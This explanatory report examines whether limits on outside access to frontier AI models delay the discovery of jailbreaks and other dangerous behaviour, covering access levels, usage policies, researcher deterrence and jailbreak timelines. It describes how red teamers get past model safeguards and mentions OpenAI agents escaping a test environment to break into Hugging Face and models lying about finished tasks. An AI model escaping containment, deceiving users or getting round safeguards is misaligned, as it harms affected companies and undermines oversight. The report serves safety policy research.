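# Does restricted outside access delay the discovery of dangerous AI behaviour?

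## What kinds of access are restricted, and how could a delay be measured?

Outside testing is the search for flaws in an AI model by people who do not work for the company that built it. These are mostly large language models, which learn to write from enormous amounts of text and increasingly act as agents, running commands and writing software with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable models. They test these models themselves and decide which outsiders may also test them, how deeply, how often and on what terms. Many researchers argue that these decisions keep dangerous behaviour hidden for longer than necessary.

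"Dangerous behaviour" covers four things. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works across many requests. Memorization is a model's storing of passages from its training data that someone can then extract word for word. A dangerous capability is an ability, such as expert-level hacking, that could cause severe harm if misused or left uncontrolled. Misaligned behaviour goes against what the developer and users wanted, such as lying about whether a task is finished. Red teaming means deliberately trying to bring out any of these.

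An outsider's access to a model depends first on who holds its weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it themselves. A closed model's weights stay on the developer's machines, and outside programs send requests and receive replies through an interface called an API. The developer decides who gets this access and in what form, according to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026). Some outside researchers are chosen testers, organisations that a developer has selected and given access by agreement, such as METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models. Most have no such agreement. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products.

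The discovery delay is how much later an outsider first finds a flaw when access is limited in a particular way than they would have without that limit. A limit can be unfair or bad for public trust without causing any delay.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: access to the model itself, information about the model, and time. It grades access to the model on an older scale. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's internals, or the right to fine-tune it, which means training it further on data the tester chooses. White-box access gives full access to the model, though a developer can provide much of this through an interface while keeping the weights on its own servers. The paper then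 combines model access, information and time into three overall levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, plus the model's written-out reasoning, a version without refusal training, and a switch for the safety filters | Standing instructions, topics left out of training, a list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
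| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning, filter responses, and the probabilities the model gave to each word | Also tool settings and a detailed account of how the developer tested | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | White-box: all internal signals, custom training methods, the filters themselves | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

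Ordinary customers get far less than AL1. They cannot turn the filters off or use a version of the model that was not trained to refuse. Most outside researchers therefore work with less than AL1, and chosen testers have often had less too. The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats that period as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had given outsiders more than 20 business days, and of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They worked from public documents, so private arrangements may have gone further.

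Embedded assessment, a newer arrangement, does not fit the table well. Outsiders work inside the company with roughly an employee's view of its systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) dates the first one to March 2026, when one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both committed in September to embedding evaluators before deployment. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats the still unsettled question of how deep an outside assessor's access should go as a central difficulty of the field.

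### Five ways a limit can delay a finding

1. The outsider may have no access. Before release, only the developer's staff and any chosen testers can touch the model, so nobody else can find a dangerous capability until customers already have it.

2. The access may be too shallow. Someone who sees only outputs has to infer everything else from them. On a public product the safety filters can also hide what the underlying model is able to do, and a refusal reveals little about ability.

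3. The outsider may get too few attempts. A rate limit caps how many requests an account may send in a given time. OpenAI counts requests and tokens (fragments of words) by the minute and by the day, and whichever allowance runs out first stops the account. The cap belongs to an organisation or project, not to each user, so ten colleagues share one allowance, which grows as the organisation buys more credit. High prices and short testing windows have a similar effect.

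4. The outsider may fear punishment. Researchers who probe a model can lose their accounts or face legal threats, and some may decide not to begin.

5. The outsider may find the flaw and be unable to publish it. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could make public, out of concern for trade secrets. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, relays the dates and the replies. Both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, and by October 8 Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on. Anthropic answered that established partners choose what they publish, while it keeps a right to review and sign off reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it removes secret details but does not want to approve whole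 reports, and that reviewers may disclose large cuts.

Several of these restrictions can apply at once. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

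### From training to fix

A flaw can exist from the day training ends, and the limits act at different points after that.

| Interval | Who can look | How limits add time |
|---|---|---|
| Training to internal use | The developer's staff | No access: no outsider can find anything yet |
| Internal use to release | Staff and chosen testers | No access for most outsiders; shallow access and few attempts for chosen testers |
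| Release to first outside finding | Anyone with an account | Shallow access, too few attempts, fear of punishment |
| Finding to report | The finder | Fear of punishment, if reporting means admitting to a broken rule |
| Report to publication | The finder and the developer | Restrictions on publishing |
| Publication to fix | The developer | Little direct effect; the developer's own speed matters most |

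The last two steps often swap places, because a finder may hold back publication until the developer has a fix.

The length of a delay depends on the date from which it is measured. Suppose a company uses a model internally for 90 days, then releases it, and an outsider finds a serious flaw ten days later. The delay is ten days if counted from release, but 100 days if counted from the start of internal use. The internal period cannot be assumed harmless, because the Hugging Face break-in happened during internal testing.

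Under the strict definition, restrictions on publishing do not delay discovery, because the first finding has already been made. But they may well delay later findings, because other researchers cannot build on a technique they have never heard of.

### A simple model of the wait

The following formula is an illustration and not an estimate of anything:

expected days to first discovery = 1 / (N × r × p × v)

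If N active testers each make r attempts per day, each attempt has probability p of triggering the flaw, and a tester who triggers it has probability v of recognising what has happened, then the expected number of recognised discoveries per day is N × r × p × v. The average wait for a recognised discovery is 1/(N × r × p × v) days.

In an invented example, 200 testers each make 50 attempts a day, the flaw appears once in 100,000 attempts, and testers recognise it half the time. Their 10,000 daily attempts produce an average of 0.1 appearances, of which 0.05 are recognised, so the average wait for discovery is 20 days. If the fear of a ban drives away 80% of the testers, the remaining 40 take an average of 100 days. If all 200 stay but can see so little that they recognise the flaw only once in a hundred appearances, the average wait is 1,000 days.

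Most of this delay disappears if the flaw is common. At p = 1/100, the full group needs about half an hour and the group of forty needs 2.4 hours. Even if testers recognise the flaw only one time in a hundred, 200 of them need only a day. Deterring four-fifths of testers adds 80 days for the rare flaw but about two hours for the common one, so a jailbreak found on release day is very little evidence of how the limits affect the discovery of rarer flaws.

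Discovery times also vary widely around the average. With a 20-day average, half of all such flaws would surface within 14 days, but one in twenty would still be hidden after 60. For a chosen tester with a fixed window of T days, the useful number is the chance of finding the flaw at all, which is 1 − e^(−T × N × r × p × v). Ten people each running 500 automated attempts a day against the same rare flaw, with v at 0.5, have a 12% chance of finding it in a five-day week and a 39% chance in 20 business days.

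Rate limits almost exclusively affect automated search. A person typing 50 prompts a day won't notice a cap of, say, 60 requests a minute. A script running continuously at that cap makes 86,400 attempts a day and would find the rare flaw in about 2.3 days on average, provided it detects the flaw as often as the human testers do. Halving the cap would double the average wait.

Test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day, according to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). A flaw that appears on average once in 100,000 queries has about a 1% chance of appearing in a thousand-query test. In a billion ordinary queries, it would appear about 10,000 times, mostly to people who are not looking for it and may not recognise it.

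Real testing breaks the formula's assumptions. The formula treats attempts as independent, but testers copy one another's tricks, and 200 people trying the same few dozen known prompts will find far less than 200 people working independently. It also holds the discovery rates constant. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), which models the search for flaws in ordinary software, assumes that the discovery rate falls along a power law, so some flaws surface only after a very long time. Finally, nobody knows p in advance. If a flaw is equally likely to have p = 1/10,000 or p = 1/1,000,000, the original 200 testers would wait either 2 days or 200 days. The average wait is 101 days, but plugging the average p into the formula gives 4 days.

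Multiplication also requires a stronger assumption, that twice the attempts always make up for half the recognition. This may sometimes be true. For example, Charnock and colleagues think that word probabilities, which give firmer results from fewer samples, could partly offset a short testing window. But they also think that different parts of access do not generally substitute for one another, because some hidden flaws are very hard to detect from outputs whatever else the tester knows. If v is zero, more attempts don't help. In one of the simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues, a detector that saw only yes-or-no outputs did no better than chance, however many queries it had.

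### Why the real delay is hard to measure

Calculating a discovery delay requires knowing when outsiders found the flaw and when they would have found it without the access restriction. The second date is hypothetical, and even the first is less certain than it seems.

A list of known jailbreaks and their dates leaves out the flaws nobody has found yet. These tend to be the hardest to find, with the longest delays, and perhaps matter the most. An average delay calculated from the list will therefore be too short.

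Some discoveries also go unrecorded because the people who make them keep them secret. A criminal who finds a working jailbreak has good reason to keep quiet, and so does a researcher who broke the terms of service to find one. The publication date is therefore only the latest possible date of the first discovery. Contracts make the record even harder to interpret. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessors' work, and that the public rarely sees the terms on which assessors are given access.

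Developers have not granted access at random. A company may bring in more testers for the model that worries it most, and independent researchers concentrate on the models with the most users. If people find flaws sooner in an open-weight model than in a closed one, open access might be the reason, but so might weaker safeguards or a larger number of testers.

Goyal and colleagues avoid the last problem by running an experiment. They train a small neural network to audit models whose true properties are already known. Across a grid of settings, they vary how many of the model's internal layers the auditor sees, how many queries it gets, and how large it is. Curves through combinations that score equally well show how much of one resource can substitute for another. This design isolates the effect of access, but the score measures accuracy on a set task. It can't be converted into days of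 delay or used to predict how a researcher worried about a lawsuit would behave.

Research on ordinary software suggests another way to measure delay. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) examines how often a second person independently reports a flaw in the Chromium or Firefox browser before the developers have patched it. Shutting out one finder would delay discovery by days if someone else usually finds the same flaw within days, but could delay it by years if others almost never do. Rediscovery can't be observed after a patch, so the rate for each day must be calculated only from flaws still unpatched by then. Doing the same for AI models would require developers to pool dated records of duplicate reports, which they mostly keep private.

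Failing that, the evidence has to come from individual cases. For each finding, one can ask when the model first became available, what access the finder needed, and how long the finder had already had that access. If someone found a flaw in an afternoon with an ordinary account, access limits caused little of the delay after the model's release. The evidence that limits delayed discovery is much stronger when someone found a flaw within days of getting deeper access, after ordinary users had missed it for months.

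## What do company rules forbid, and do they deter researchers?

Anyone who opens an account with an AI company accepts a contract, which usually consists of terms of service and a usage policy listing what customers may not do with the model. Breaking the usage policy also breaks the terms, and the company can then close the account or sue. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI all forbid people from bypassing their models' safeguards. Searching for jailbreaks means trying to do this, so a researcher who starts without permission breaches the contract from the first attempt.

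### The rules in late 2026

OpenAI has the widest ban. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, prohibit "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing". Read literally, the testing ban covers anyone who checks a model for dangerous behaviour without an invitation, even if they never attempt a jailbreak. The testing ban is at least a year old, because a customer's copy of the policies printed on 3 October 2025 includes it. OpenAI permits "model evaluation and benchmarking", but this permission appears in a passage about training rival models and applies only "within these boundaries", and it isn't clear that it would cover a safety test OpenAI hadn't asked for.

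OpenAI takes a much friendlier position in its older *Sharing & publication policy*, which still refers to GPT-3. It welcomes research publications about its API, particularly on weaknesses and safety problems, and lists red teaming among the subjects for which it may subsidise access. It also says it may take "appropriate actions" to protect users when a publication deals with security or misuse. A careful researcher who read both documents would probably ask OpenAI what is allowed.

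Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans intentionally bypassing guardrails, for instance by jailbreaking or prompt injection (slipping hostile instructions into what a model reads), "without prior authorization from Anthropic". The current version dates from 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy* on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Google (2026) forbids "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection" in the general terms that also govern Search and Maps, except in its own safety and bug testing programmes. xAI, which now issues its rules under the name SpaceXSI, bans the same three things and lets people circumvent safeguards only if they belong to an "official Red Team" or have "official written consent" (SpaceXSI, 2026). In January 2025 it had asked only for its "official blessing".

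Most of the rules on automated querying and data extraction are in separate consumer terms, including OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025). Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also bans circumventing safety filters. It has the loosest exception of any company's rules, under which Google "may make exceptions" on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds.

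| Company | Getting past safeguards | Automated querying and extraction | Training on outputs | Who can get an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No circumvention; no "unsolicited safety testing" | Consumers may not extract data or output by program, or get around rate limits | No training of substitutes for OpenAI's models | Approved partners, case by case |
| Anthropic | No jailbreaking or prompt injection | Consumers may not scrape, or use bots without an API key | No training of any AI model without authorization | Anyone with prior authorization |
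| Google | No jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection | No automated access against a web page's machine-readable instructions; no reverse engineering for trade secrets | No developing of machine learning models | People in Google's testing programmes; possibly scientists |
| SpaceXSI | No jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection | No scraping, unauthorized bots or getting around rate limits | No competing models; no distilling | Official red team members; holders of written consent |

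All of these exceptions depend on the company's permission, so testing carefully and reporting the findings is not enough to protect an outside researcher. Google's scientific exception comes closest to offering that protection, but Google decides when to apply it.

Meta is a different case because it released the weights of its Llama models. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids any action to "intentionally circumvent or remove usage restrictions or other safety measures", but someone who has already downloaded the weights has no account for Meta to close. Meta also offers models through an API. According to ConductAtlas (2026), in July Meta renamed this service the Meta Model API, extended its terms beyond Llama, and dropped a rule that had kept out platforms with more than 700 million monthly users. It also removed the wording about fine-tuning, a common form of grey-box access.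 The service has become easier for large businesses to use, but not necessarily better for researchers.

### Which tests break the rules?

Researchers can do plenty of outside testing without a jailbreak. For example, they can give an agent ordinary tasks, as a customer would, and check whether it lies about finishing them. Running a published benchmark is usually allowed too, though an earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses banned tools that "probe, scan or attempt to penetrate or benchmark any Services".

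Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to fit within the rules because the tester has to get past the model's refusals, though there are some legitimate ways to do this. Anthropic runs verification programmes in cybersecurity and the life sciences, through which approved applicants can get adjusted safeguards. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) let developers lower the safety settings where "necessary and appropriate", but forbade them to bypass the remaining protections.

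Whether the rules forbid a memorization study depends largely on which product the researcher uses. OpenAI tells consumers not to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output", which, read literally, covers any script that saves ChatGPT's replies. The rule for business customers, who use the API, is narrower: a June 2025 copy of OpenAI's services agreement forbids extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services". APIs are made for scripted requests, so a memorization study that uses one is less likely to break the rules, although whether OpenAI permits the extraction of training data is still open to argument.

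Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and OpenAI also forbids attempts to "extract protected reasoning" by circumventing safeguards or reverse engineering. Charnock and colleagues include this reasoning in even the lowest of their three access levels, because an evaluator may learn things from it that the final answer leaves out. An ordinary customer who suspects that a model is planning to deceive its user is limited to the reasoning OpenAI chooses to display.

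The rules on training are meant to stop competitors from copying a model by training their own on its answers, but some also restrict safety work. Suppose a university group wants to train a small classifier to spot harmful replies from Claude, Anthropic's model, using real replies as examples. The group would need authorization under Anthropic's wording, because the ban covers training "an AI model" of any kind. OpenAI's narrower ban on building substitutes probably wouldn't cover the project.

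Anthropic's consumer terms also include a catch-all clause that forbids users from doing anything that Anthropic reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Publishing a serious flaw in a chatbot is likely to harm its maker's reputation. The clause governs the Claude app and website, while separate commercial terms cover the API. Anthropic may never have meant the clause to apply to research, but a university lawyer reading it for the first time wouldn't know that.

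Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, found this kind of uncertainty across the industry. They collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025 and compared them clause by clause, starting with Anthropic's because those were the most comprehensive. All five companies banned abuse of their platforms, often including breaches of guardrails. Google's rules were so scattered that the team had trouble telling which applied to Gemini. They write that researchers have to guess whether a company reads a vague clause the same way they do, and that the company may change its terms during a project. The team studied only documents, so their evidence shows that the rules are unclear but not how many people changed their plans as a result.

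### What happens to researchers who break them?

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. They recorded what access outsiders could get, whether each company ran a bug bounty or promised researchers any protection, and how openly it enforced its rules. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

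The account suspensions they describe are the most direct evidence of punishment. To their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts in the course of public interest research, Midjourney most often. They withheld most of the details to protect the people involved, but they do describe the case of Reid Southen, an artist who worked with the writer and scientist Gary Marcus to show that Midjourney's image generator had what the two called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended Southen's account without warning or explanation. He soon lost hundreds of dollars in subscription fees, and he had difficulty opening new accounts because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. Midjourney's terms at the time warned that if users knowingly infringed intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to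 come find You and collect that money from You".

Southen is a co-author of the paper, so this is partly a first-hand complaint. More importantly, the team counted companies, not researchers. Four companies had each suspended at least one account, but nobody can work out the risk of suspension from that without knowing how many people were doing similar tests. The team also says that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax.

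They also describe a legal risk. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil suits over unauthorized access to a computer, and copyright law allows suits against people who bypass certain technical protections. How either law would apply to an attack on an AI model is complicated. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but companies can still sue them. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued that the newspaper's probing of its models amounted to hacking.

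Some procedures have improved since then. Google and Anthropic now both offer appeals. Google promises to give notice and reasons before a suspension when it reasonably can, with exceptions for matters such as security. Anthropic lists warnings and slower access among its possible responses, and tells users that hitting an automatic block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

The underlying bans remain, and some penalties can now affect people other than the person who ran the test. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, guidance for developers using GPT-5, describes a system that monitors for risky biological or chemical activity. OpenAI can block an individual's identifier and "cannot currently unblock" it. After repeated violations, a whole organisation can lose access. If a university shares one account, a single red teamer's chemistry prompts could therefore interrupt the work of colleagues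 who had no part in the testing. Anthropic's consumer terms add a financial risk by requiring users who breach them to cover the company's losses, including reasonable lawyers' fees.

### Signs that researchers hold back

Longpre and colleagues also drew on informal discussions among themselves and with other people who test AI models. They observe that many researchers wait until someone else has tried a kind of test without being punished, and then keep their own work close to that precedent. Important safety research may start late or cover less ground as a result, they argue. If everyone waits for someone else to go first, even a small risk of suspension could delay an entire line of work, though a single team willing to take that risk could end the delay.

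Other researchers run a milder version of the test. They might use harmless prompts instead of dangerous ones, or test only text when testing images or the model's use of tools would reveal more. Some share their results only with close contacts because they don't know what they can safely publish. Counting suspended accounts would not capture any of these effects.

The authors acknowledge that this evidence is weak. Their sample consists of people who chose to do safety research, so it should understate deterrence by leaving out those who lacked access or whom the legal uncertainty put off entirely. But the discussions took place among people campaigning for more protection, in the form of a safe harbor, who may remember the obstacles better than the many tests that went smoothly. Readers can't tell from the paper which bias is larger.

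A more recent case is small but well documented. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied whether the wording of a red team's instructions changes how much harmful behaviour it brings out. They had an AI model revise instructions from five real red-teaming exercises into 45 versions and turn each version into 100 attacks. They ran these against five open-weight models, for 22,500 attacks in all. They also had permission to test one closed model, but several other companies did not reply to their requests, and they did not attack those companies' models. Four of the nine authors work at Google, so this was not a team of unknown outsiders.

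Feffer and colleagues weren't necessarily afraid. They present the decision as a matter of ethics and respect for the terms, and say that they accepted a narrower study as a result. Either way, the effect on discovery is the same, because a competent team had the attacks ready and didn't run them, even though nobody had refused them permission. Unsuccessful applicants for OpenAI's subsidised research access may also never receive an explicit refusal, because OpenAI contacts only the people it selects.

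The limits on which models the study could test probably didn't change its main conclusion, since the patterns also held on the closed model, though attacks succeeded less often there. But the choice of model still mattered a good deal. Switching models changed the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.31 on average, compared with 1.24 for switching the type of harm. The effect of narrower instructions also varied. On GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time, but instructions naming a specific harm succeeded only 5.3% of the time. On Mistral-Small, another open-weight model, a similar narrowing of instructions about threats to people's autonomy lowered the rate only from 26.6% to 21.4%. Tests on the available models therefore can't show exactly where the untested ones are weak.

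The team's five open-weight models were all from the Mistral and GLM families, whose licences permit adversarial testing. Open weights have attracted researchers for years, partly because they remove the risk of a ban. Longpre and colleagues reported in 2024 that most independent red teaming focused on Meta's Llama models, which people could test on their own machines, and on OpenAI's, which were powerful and widely used. If researchers choose models partly by how risky they are to test, less popular closed models get less scrutiny, and a lack of published flaws is weak evidence that such a model is safe.

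### The comparison with social media

Social media researchers have faced similar problems. Twitter ended free access to its API in 2023, and in 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking how public posts spread. Davidson and colleagues describe a wider trend of platforms reducing, charging for or removing researchers' access, and in some cases barring them from sharing data even for peer review. Longpre and colleagues report account suspensions, letters demanding that researchers stop, and a general fear of being sued. They worry that AI companies will do the same, since restricting access also reduces bad publicity.

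An AI developer has more control than a social network over what researchers can see. Researchers can read many social media posts because those posts are public, but only the developer can see what its chatbot tells other users.

In other respects, AI researchers are better off than social media researchers. They can produce new evidence by asking a language model questions, often with just a paid account, and they can try out a method on an open-weight model first. Someone studying how a rumour spread needs records of what millions of people posted, and there may be no substitute for the platform's data. A sharp fall in social media studies after an API closed would therefore be a poor guide to how much AI research a similar closure would prevent. It would be a better guide to research on how people use chatbots, which depends on records that only the developers hold.

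### Does deterrence make discovery later?

Southen was suspended after finding the flaw, so the suspensions can't have delayed the original discovery, though they made further testing slower and more expensive. Feffer and colleagues did avoid testing some models, but nobody knows whether their attacks would have exposed anything new in those models. The first-mover effect is a real way for delay to happen, but Longpre and colleagues don't link it to a particular flaw or estimate how many days it adds.

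There is also a good deal of evidence that the bans don't stop all such research. Longpre and colleagues list many flaws that outsiders found in released models while company terms prohibited much of that work, including jailbreaks in less common languages, automatically generated attacks, and ways to remove safety training through the companies' own fine-tuning services. In a 2026 review of the field, Feffer and colleagues gathered 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some came from the companies themselves or used open-weight models, so the total doesn't measure how often researchers broke the rules, but it does show that red teaming remained an active field.

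Whether deterrence causes delay depends mostly on who stays away. If only ten teams have the skills to find a flaw and eight stay away because of the rules, the average wait becomes five times as long. But losing those eight teams would make almost no difference if ten thousand hobbyists could find the flaw just as easily. Deterrence is most likely to delay the discovery of flaws that take specialist knowledge, expensive equipment or months of steady access, because the people with those resources tend to have institutions, lawyers and other projects that depend on the same account.

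A convincing case that company rules delayed a discovery would need dates for both the shelved test and the later discovery. For example, a team might shelve a planned test in March on a lawyer's advice, and someone else might find the flaw in November by running the same test. Ethics boards and university legal offices may well have records of shelved tests, but they have little reason to publish them.

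People who intend to misuse a model have much less to fear from its terms of service than honest researchers do. Longpre and colleagues point out that the rules can discourage these researchers from investigating the same weaknesses that malicious users are already exploiting. In that case, the rules may not delay the first discovery of a weakness, but they greatly delay the first report to the developer.

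## Were jailbreaks found later because of the limits?

Access limits should delay the discovery of jailbreaks less than that of the other three kinds of dangerous behaviour. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a model and see from its answer whether the attempt worked, and many people do, even when the terms of service forbid it. But some companies have built much stronger safeguards since 2024, and experts now need hours to get past the best of them. Access limits could therefore matter much more for models with these safeguards than for older models.

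### What counts as success?

The date of the first jailbreak depends on what counts as one, and researchers often leave this vague. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. It then applied eight automated judges from those papers to the same answers. For one attack on two small open-weight models, the success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge. One judge rated Llama-3 as clearly weaker than Llama-2, while the human labels showed little difference between them. The crudest judge only checks for refusal phrases, so it would count an obvious joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla as a successful attack.

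By that standard, somebody jailbreaks nearly every model within minutes of its release. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 advanced systems since 2023, uses a much stricter standard. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes universal jailbreaks that draw out answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The dates below follow AISI's standard as closely as the published accounts allow.

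### Dates for recent releases

Most of these dates come from system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes alongside its models. The 2025 entry comes from *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher whose team's job is to attack models.

| Model | Release | First credible public report | Who found the jailbreak | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | By 1 December 2025 | AISI | Chosen tester, working with OpenAI |
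| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | Release day | AISI | Chosen tester, before release |
| GPT-5.6 | 9 July 2026 | Release day | AISI | Chosen tester with grey-box access, before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Release day | OpenAI's own red team; no qualifying find by four outside firms | Staff could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies |

The GPT-5 date is only an upper limit, because Davies mentions the attacks without dating them. The table also covers a single company, so it can't show whether other developers' models took longer to jailbreak.

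The first reports of jailbreaks in GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 came on the day each model was released. AISI had found the jailbreaks before the public could use the models, and OpenAI disclosed them at launch. These cases are therefore evidence about chosen testers, and they don't show that the limits did no harm. Nobody knows how long an ordinary customer would have needed to find the same jailbreaks.

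A better measure would be the time from when testers got access to when they broke the safeguards, but only some of these dates are public. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), four private red-teaming firms began work on 3 June, 36 days before the release, and by the release OpenAI had fixed everything they found. The card doesn't give dates for the individual findings.

### Why ordinary jailbreaks surface quickly

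Most jailbreaks can cause embarrassment without meeting AISI's standard, and these tend to appear very soon after a release. Many people try to find them and can tell within seconds whether they have succeeded, so the number of testers and the chance of recognising the flaw are both high in the formula for the expected wait. By contrast, if a model lies about having finished a task, thousands of users might receive the lie without any of them noticing.

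Jailbreaks are also easy to reuse. AISI's expert jailbroke one leading system in ten minutes by finding and applying a weakness that was already public. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found that attacks developed on open-weight models also worked on closed ones, including ChatGPT. Researchers can still experiment on open-weight models without risking an account ban, and these models are fairly close to the frontier in ability. In 2026 AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

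Old attacks may now carry over less well, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests using a fixed set of attacks written to defeat GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks, while GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. For hacking attacks, the figures were 59.0% and 91.5%. OpenAI had trained Astra against similar attacks, but half of the test attacks came from an attacker model that it had kept out of the training. These figures are for the model alone. The public product also has separate filters that check inputs and outputs, and nobody can download those filters to practise on.

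The protection is also uneven. Davies describes one model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. AISI also found that models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. This unevenness explains how a system card can describe a model as very robust and people on social media can break it the same afternoon, since they are usually attacking different parts of the model from those the card describes.

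Access limits probably delayed the discovery of common, poorly defended jailbreaks by hours or days at most. This estimate does not apply to the well-defended categories.

### How long do experts need?

AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. By December 2025, they had found one in every system AISI had tested, but the time it took varied greatly.

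| Systems | Type of request | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| First of two leading systems, 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Second of the two, released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different companies, late 2025 | Universal jailbreaks | From about 30 minutes to about 5 hours |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Hacking | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Hacking | "Often" within hours, in every round of testing |

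The first two rows are the most informative, because the same institute tested the same category of request on both systems and the time needed for a successful attack rose about fortyfold. The second system also required a new attack, whereas a known one had worked on the first. AISI attributes the increase to extra layers of defence, including additional safety training, real-time monitoring, and faster repair of known jailbreaks. It found almost no link between a model's capability and its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097, so capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation), but companies that spent more on defence had better defences.

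The later rows concern hacking, which companies had defended less heavily than biology, so their six hours should not be read as a decline from seven. If hacking was among the categories that took Davies's team ten minutes in 2025, six hours in April 2026 is a large improvement. The GPT-5.6 testers also had much more help from OpenAI than a normal attacker would, which should have made their work faster. Davies calls expert time a "pretty rough metric".

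These figures also measure hours of work, not calendar time. A jailbreak that takes seven hours to find could appear the day after release if the right person starts immediately, or several months later if that person has no account, no permission, or a more pressing project. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. As safeguards improve, fewer outsiders can find a universal jailbreak, and it matters more whether those who can are able to get access.

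### Why bans matter more as attacks get longer

A tester who needs only ten minutes to find a jailbreak will rarely be banned, but a longer search carries a much higher risk. Suppose each hostile prompt had a 2% chance of triggering a ban (an invented figure). A tester who needed 10 prompts would have an 82% chance of finishing on one account, and one who needed 100 would have a 13% chance. A tester who needed 500 would lose ten accounts on average, and few university researchers will open that many under different names to get around a ban.

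Rate limits do less damage because they only slow the search, but automated attacks can require an enormous number of attempts. OpenAI's automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years. When OpenAI switched off blocking, the best attack it found barely reduced the model's hacking ability, from 83.6% of test tasks solved to 83.0%. The attack succeeded 10% of the time against the early safeguards and never succeeded after further repairs.

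No outsider could run a search on that scale through a capped account, but automated searches by outsiders can still work, because a clever method can make up for a lot of missing computing power. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

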